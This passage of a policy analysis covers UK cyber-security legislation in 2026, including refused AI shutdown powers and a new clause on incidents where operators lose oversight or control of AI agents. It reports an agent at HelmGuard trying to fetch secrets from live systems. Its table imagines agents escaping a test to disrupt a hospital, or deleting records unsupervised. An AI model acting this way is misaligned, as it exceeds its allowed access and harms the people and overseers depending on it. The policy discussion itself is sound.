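Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar amendment in the Lords. He called the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it reached critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government refused in September. Mondaq quotes its reply that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model in Britain would not stop it elsewhere.

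The government is right about models on foreign servers, but the power could still be used to switch off a model running in a data centre in Slough. The same bill assumes that Parliament has authority over data centres there, whoever owns them.

Blocking a foreign model could also protect people in Britain, even if the model went on causing harm abroad. Aviation regulators accept this limit. In March 2019, the UK banned the Boeing 737 MAX from its airspace a day before the United States grounded it, although British officials had no power over flights elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, because people could evade a block on a foreign AI service much more easily than an airline could evade an airspace ban.

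The government's reason also has no bearing on the preparations in Sobel's clause, and ministers could have kept those requirements while rejecting the shutdown power. Exercises and a secure line to data centres would be useful if an operator agreed to switch off a customer voluntarily, or if ministers used emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act. PauseAI UK had made a similar suggestion in January, saying that the bill did not require operators to be able to disable an AI system before a crisis, or to have a fallback. Without a fallback, a hospital might keep a compromised AI system running because switching it off would stop treatment.

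Better objections to the power were that the 2004 Act may already allow a shutdown in the worst cases, that a data centre's other customers would suffer, and that security teams might lose the models they were using to defend themselves. These are reasons to draft the power carefully, or to do without it.

Dependence on foreign technology limits what Britain can do, but it is partly a result of policy. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposed powers but said they solved only half the problem, because foreign companies could switch off services that Britain relied on. Civo would gain from more spending on British suppliers. Even so, the government weakened its position when it opposed a shutdown power by arguing that so much AI is foreign, because three months earlier MPs had voted down a strategy for dealing with that reliance.

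### What ministers announced on 12 October

The government changed its approach within weeks. On 12 October, Narayan, by then AI minister, spoke at Imperial College London. He thought a breach like the Medicare one was "likely, if not inevitable" in the UK, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

He announced that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), the NCSC and AISI would together develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The government would also amend the cyber bill to deal with loss of control, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. This was close to what Narayan had turned down in February.

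The government explained that serious incidents with AI agents might develop faster and spread more widely than existing response arrangements can handle, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. This is the main argument for preparedness, and ministers had not made it in the March answer.

Most of the rest was prevention. Ministers would use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Two pilots had already helped to fix more than 1,000 such weaknesses. According to Muncaster, the government's monitoring service had cut the average time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, would lead a programme to strengthen cyber defences across government, and a National Cyber Action Plan would follow.

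Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that ministers were only considering or exploring most of the measures and had offered no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers. She also thought compulsory reporting might apply only to the victims. An amendment a week later addressed part of her criticism, but the details were still missing.

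Narayan also said AISI was again testing American models before release. In September, President Trump had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until US laboratories had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. The UK government then persuaded the White House to restore access. AISI currently has no right to see a model if an American president objects. That affects response as well as testing, because AISI would find it much harder to advise during an emergency about a model it had never seen.

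### The clause on AI agents

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, and peers added the clause to the bill. The clause would help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations would set the detailed rules, after consultation with industry.

According to Miller in *Cyber security*, the clause lets the government gather information about incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, who works at HelmGuard, a company that monitors its own AI agents, objects that most businesses don't know what their agents are doing, and that a business cannot lose oversight it never had.

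His objection has some force. If nobody was watching an agent, a lawyer could argue that there was no oversight to lose. But the phrase also includes control, and a company that gives an agent access to its systems usually has some control at the start. The regulations could settle this by specifying that a failure to supervise an agent counts.

The table applies the phrase to some invented cases. It is one reading of the words, and the regulations could change the answers.

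| Case | Did a loss of oversight or control cause it? |
|---|---|
| A developer's agents escape a test and disrupt a British hospital | Yes |
| Criminals direct an agent to attack the hospital, and it does what they ask | Probably not, though the hospital would still have to report a significant attack |
| The hospital's own agent deletes records while nobody is supervising it | Unclear, for the reason Miller gives |
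| An agent tries to steal passwords but the hospital's defences stop it | Possibly, but the hospital might not have to tell anyone |
| Researchers use a model to find serious flaws in common software | No |

Several of these cases could cause the same damage, so the clause is too narrow to be the government's only source of information about AI incidents. It is better suited to cases where an agent does something nobody intended, which is the problem ordinary cyber law handles worst.

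The fourth case resembles one at HelmGuard, where an agent tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. Miller says reporting such a near miss would be voluntary under the bill. If the clause uses the bill's broad definition of an incident, the government might have the power to ask about this event but no reliable way of learning that it had happened. The October promise on near misses would then achieve little unless the regulations went further.

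MPs debated the bill again in late November. According to Miller, Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, and he replied that he might have to write to her. The July attack on Hugging Face would have been an obvious example if the victim had been a British company covered by the bill. The minister may have been badly briefed, but operators will need several examples to know what officials expect of them.

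### Would the clause reach foreign developers?

Elle Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause goes much further than ministers admit. She says it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions if they refuse. The developer of a model used by an energy company or data centre could come under the bill as a critical supplier.

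Smith wrote this in an opinion piece against the clause, but it is compatible with Miller's description, since inspections and tests are ways of gathering information. If she is right, it answers Polo's complaint about victims, because officials could question the developer, which usually knows most about why an agent misbehaved. A foreign company might not comply, though one that sells to British energy companies has a reason to.

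Smith's objection about scrutiny is stronger. The government introduced an important power at a late stage, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. The government will also settle much of the detail in regulations, which Parliament usually cannot amend. If the power had been introduced earlier, MPs and peers could have asked in committee which companies it covered.

She also warns that regulation could delay Britain's access to new models, citing GovAI research that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The UK had no general AI law during that period, so the British delays must have had other causes, such as data protection rules or commercial decisions. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the effect of a duty to answer questions after an incident.

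The government's October changes also limit which countries officials can share information with under the bill. Telecompaper lists the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, which include the United States and Australia. Most of the leading Western developers are in those countries, but Japan, South Korea and Singapore are not included, so officials might need another legal route to warn them about a faulty agent.

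### Has the bill become law?

The bill had not become law by 1 December 2026, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* described it as upcoming.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | The government introduces the bill |
| 5 February 2026 | A Commons committee considers reporting rules for AI failures, and Spencer withdraws them |
| 16 June | The Commons finishes its first consideration of the bill |
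| September | The government refuses Lord Clement-Jones's shutdown powers |
| 12 October | Narayan announces work on agent incidents and near misses |
| 19 October | The government tables its clause on AI agents |
| 3 November | The government publishes a factsheet |
| Late November | MPs debate the bill, now with the clause on AI agents |

Both Houses must agree on the same text before the King can approve it. The clause on AI agents also needs regulations, and ministers have promised to consult on those first, so officials are unlikely to use it for some time. Until then, they will depend on existing law and on what companies choose to tell them.

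Before the end of November, a large attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. ITPro describes it as AI-fuelled. PauseAI UK had warned in January that the bill mostly leaves out public bodies such as government departments, so its new duties might not have applied even if they had been in force.

### Which department is in charge?

DSIT no longer exists. DCMS now sponsors the bill, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, and has proposed 64 government amendments. The change should not affect the powers, because Acts of Parliament normally give powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department.

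It matters more for planning, because DSIT had seemed the natural department to lead the response to a runaway model. DCMS has inherited at least some of DSIT's work, but the October announcement divided responsibility further. DCMS works with the NCSC and AISI on agent incidents, Jarvis leads on cyber defence, and he, Narayan and the DCMS cyber minister jointly lead the search for weaknesses in government systems. This division is workable for preparation, but during an incident officials need to know which minister decides.

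Enforcement of the existing rules is also split among twelve regulators. If an AI agent ran in a data centre, rented its servers through a cloud company and then attacked a water company, three regulators could be involved. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which the government opposes. The NCSC receives every notification, so it can combine the reports, but it would also need a quick way to pass them to AISI.

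### Prevention or preparedness?

In October the government also announced £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory. The table groups the autumn measures by main purpose.

| Measure | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Using frontier AI to fix weaknesses in government systems | Prevention |
| Restored access to American models for AISI | Prevention, though it would also help AISI to advise during an incident |
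| £120 million for AISI | Mostly prevention if AISI spends it on testing and research, as it has until now |
| £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory | Either, depending on whether it works on stopping attacks or on responding to outbreaks |
| Ways to respond to and contain agent incidents | Preparedness |
| The clause on AI agents | Learning after an incident, to prevent the next one |
| NCSC guidance on disruptive cyberattacks | All four phases |

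The last item, guidance from the NCSC, has had the least attention but may be the most immediately useful. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the NCSC published it on 1 October to explain how to reduce the risk of a highly disruptive cyberattack, prepare for one and recover from it. It covers the first response, restoring a minimum level of service, and the longer rebuilding. A hospital can follow this advice whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI agent, but unlike the bill's duties, it is voluntary.

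Even a small share of AISI's money would improve preparedness. For example, 5% of the £120 million would be £6 million, enough to employ 20 specialists for three years at £100,000 a year each. They could work on prevention most of the time and take turns being on call, which would reduce the conflict between testing models and responding to incidents.

### How much of this did CLTR ask for?

CLTR had wanted information, powers and practice to be ready before a crisis. The government has gone furthest on information.

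| What CLTR wanted | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Power to obtain information from AI companies | Partly in the bill, but only after some incidents, and dependent on regulations |
| Compulsory reporting of serious incidents by AI companies | Operators of essential services will have to report, but it is unclear whether developers will |
| Power to direct AI companies during a crisis | Ministers can direct organisations covered by the bill over threats to national security, which may not include developers |
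| Power to restrict access to a model | Refused, at least in the form of a shutdown power |
| Regular exercises with leading AI companies | Not among the main October announcements, though the work on agent incidents could lead to them |
| A national AI security strategy | The nearest equivalent is the National Cyber Action Plan, due in December |

A power to ask questions after an incident could still give ministers some of the evidence they need for emergency regulations. If an agent damaged one company, the answers could help protect other companies. But CLTR wanted the government to have information about dangerous models before an incident, and the clause does not provide that.

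The lack of exercises would be the easiest gap to close, because exercises need no new law and AISI, the NCSC and the developers already work together. Ministers could also use an exercise to find out whether the powers they rejected in September would have helped.

Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" as AI systems become able to build themselves, according to ITPro. He wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI when the UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and one of its principles would be that developers report incidents quickly. His case would be stronger if British law already required them to do so.
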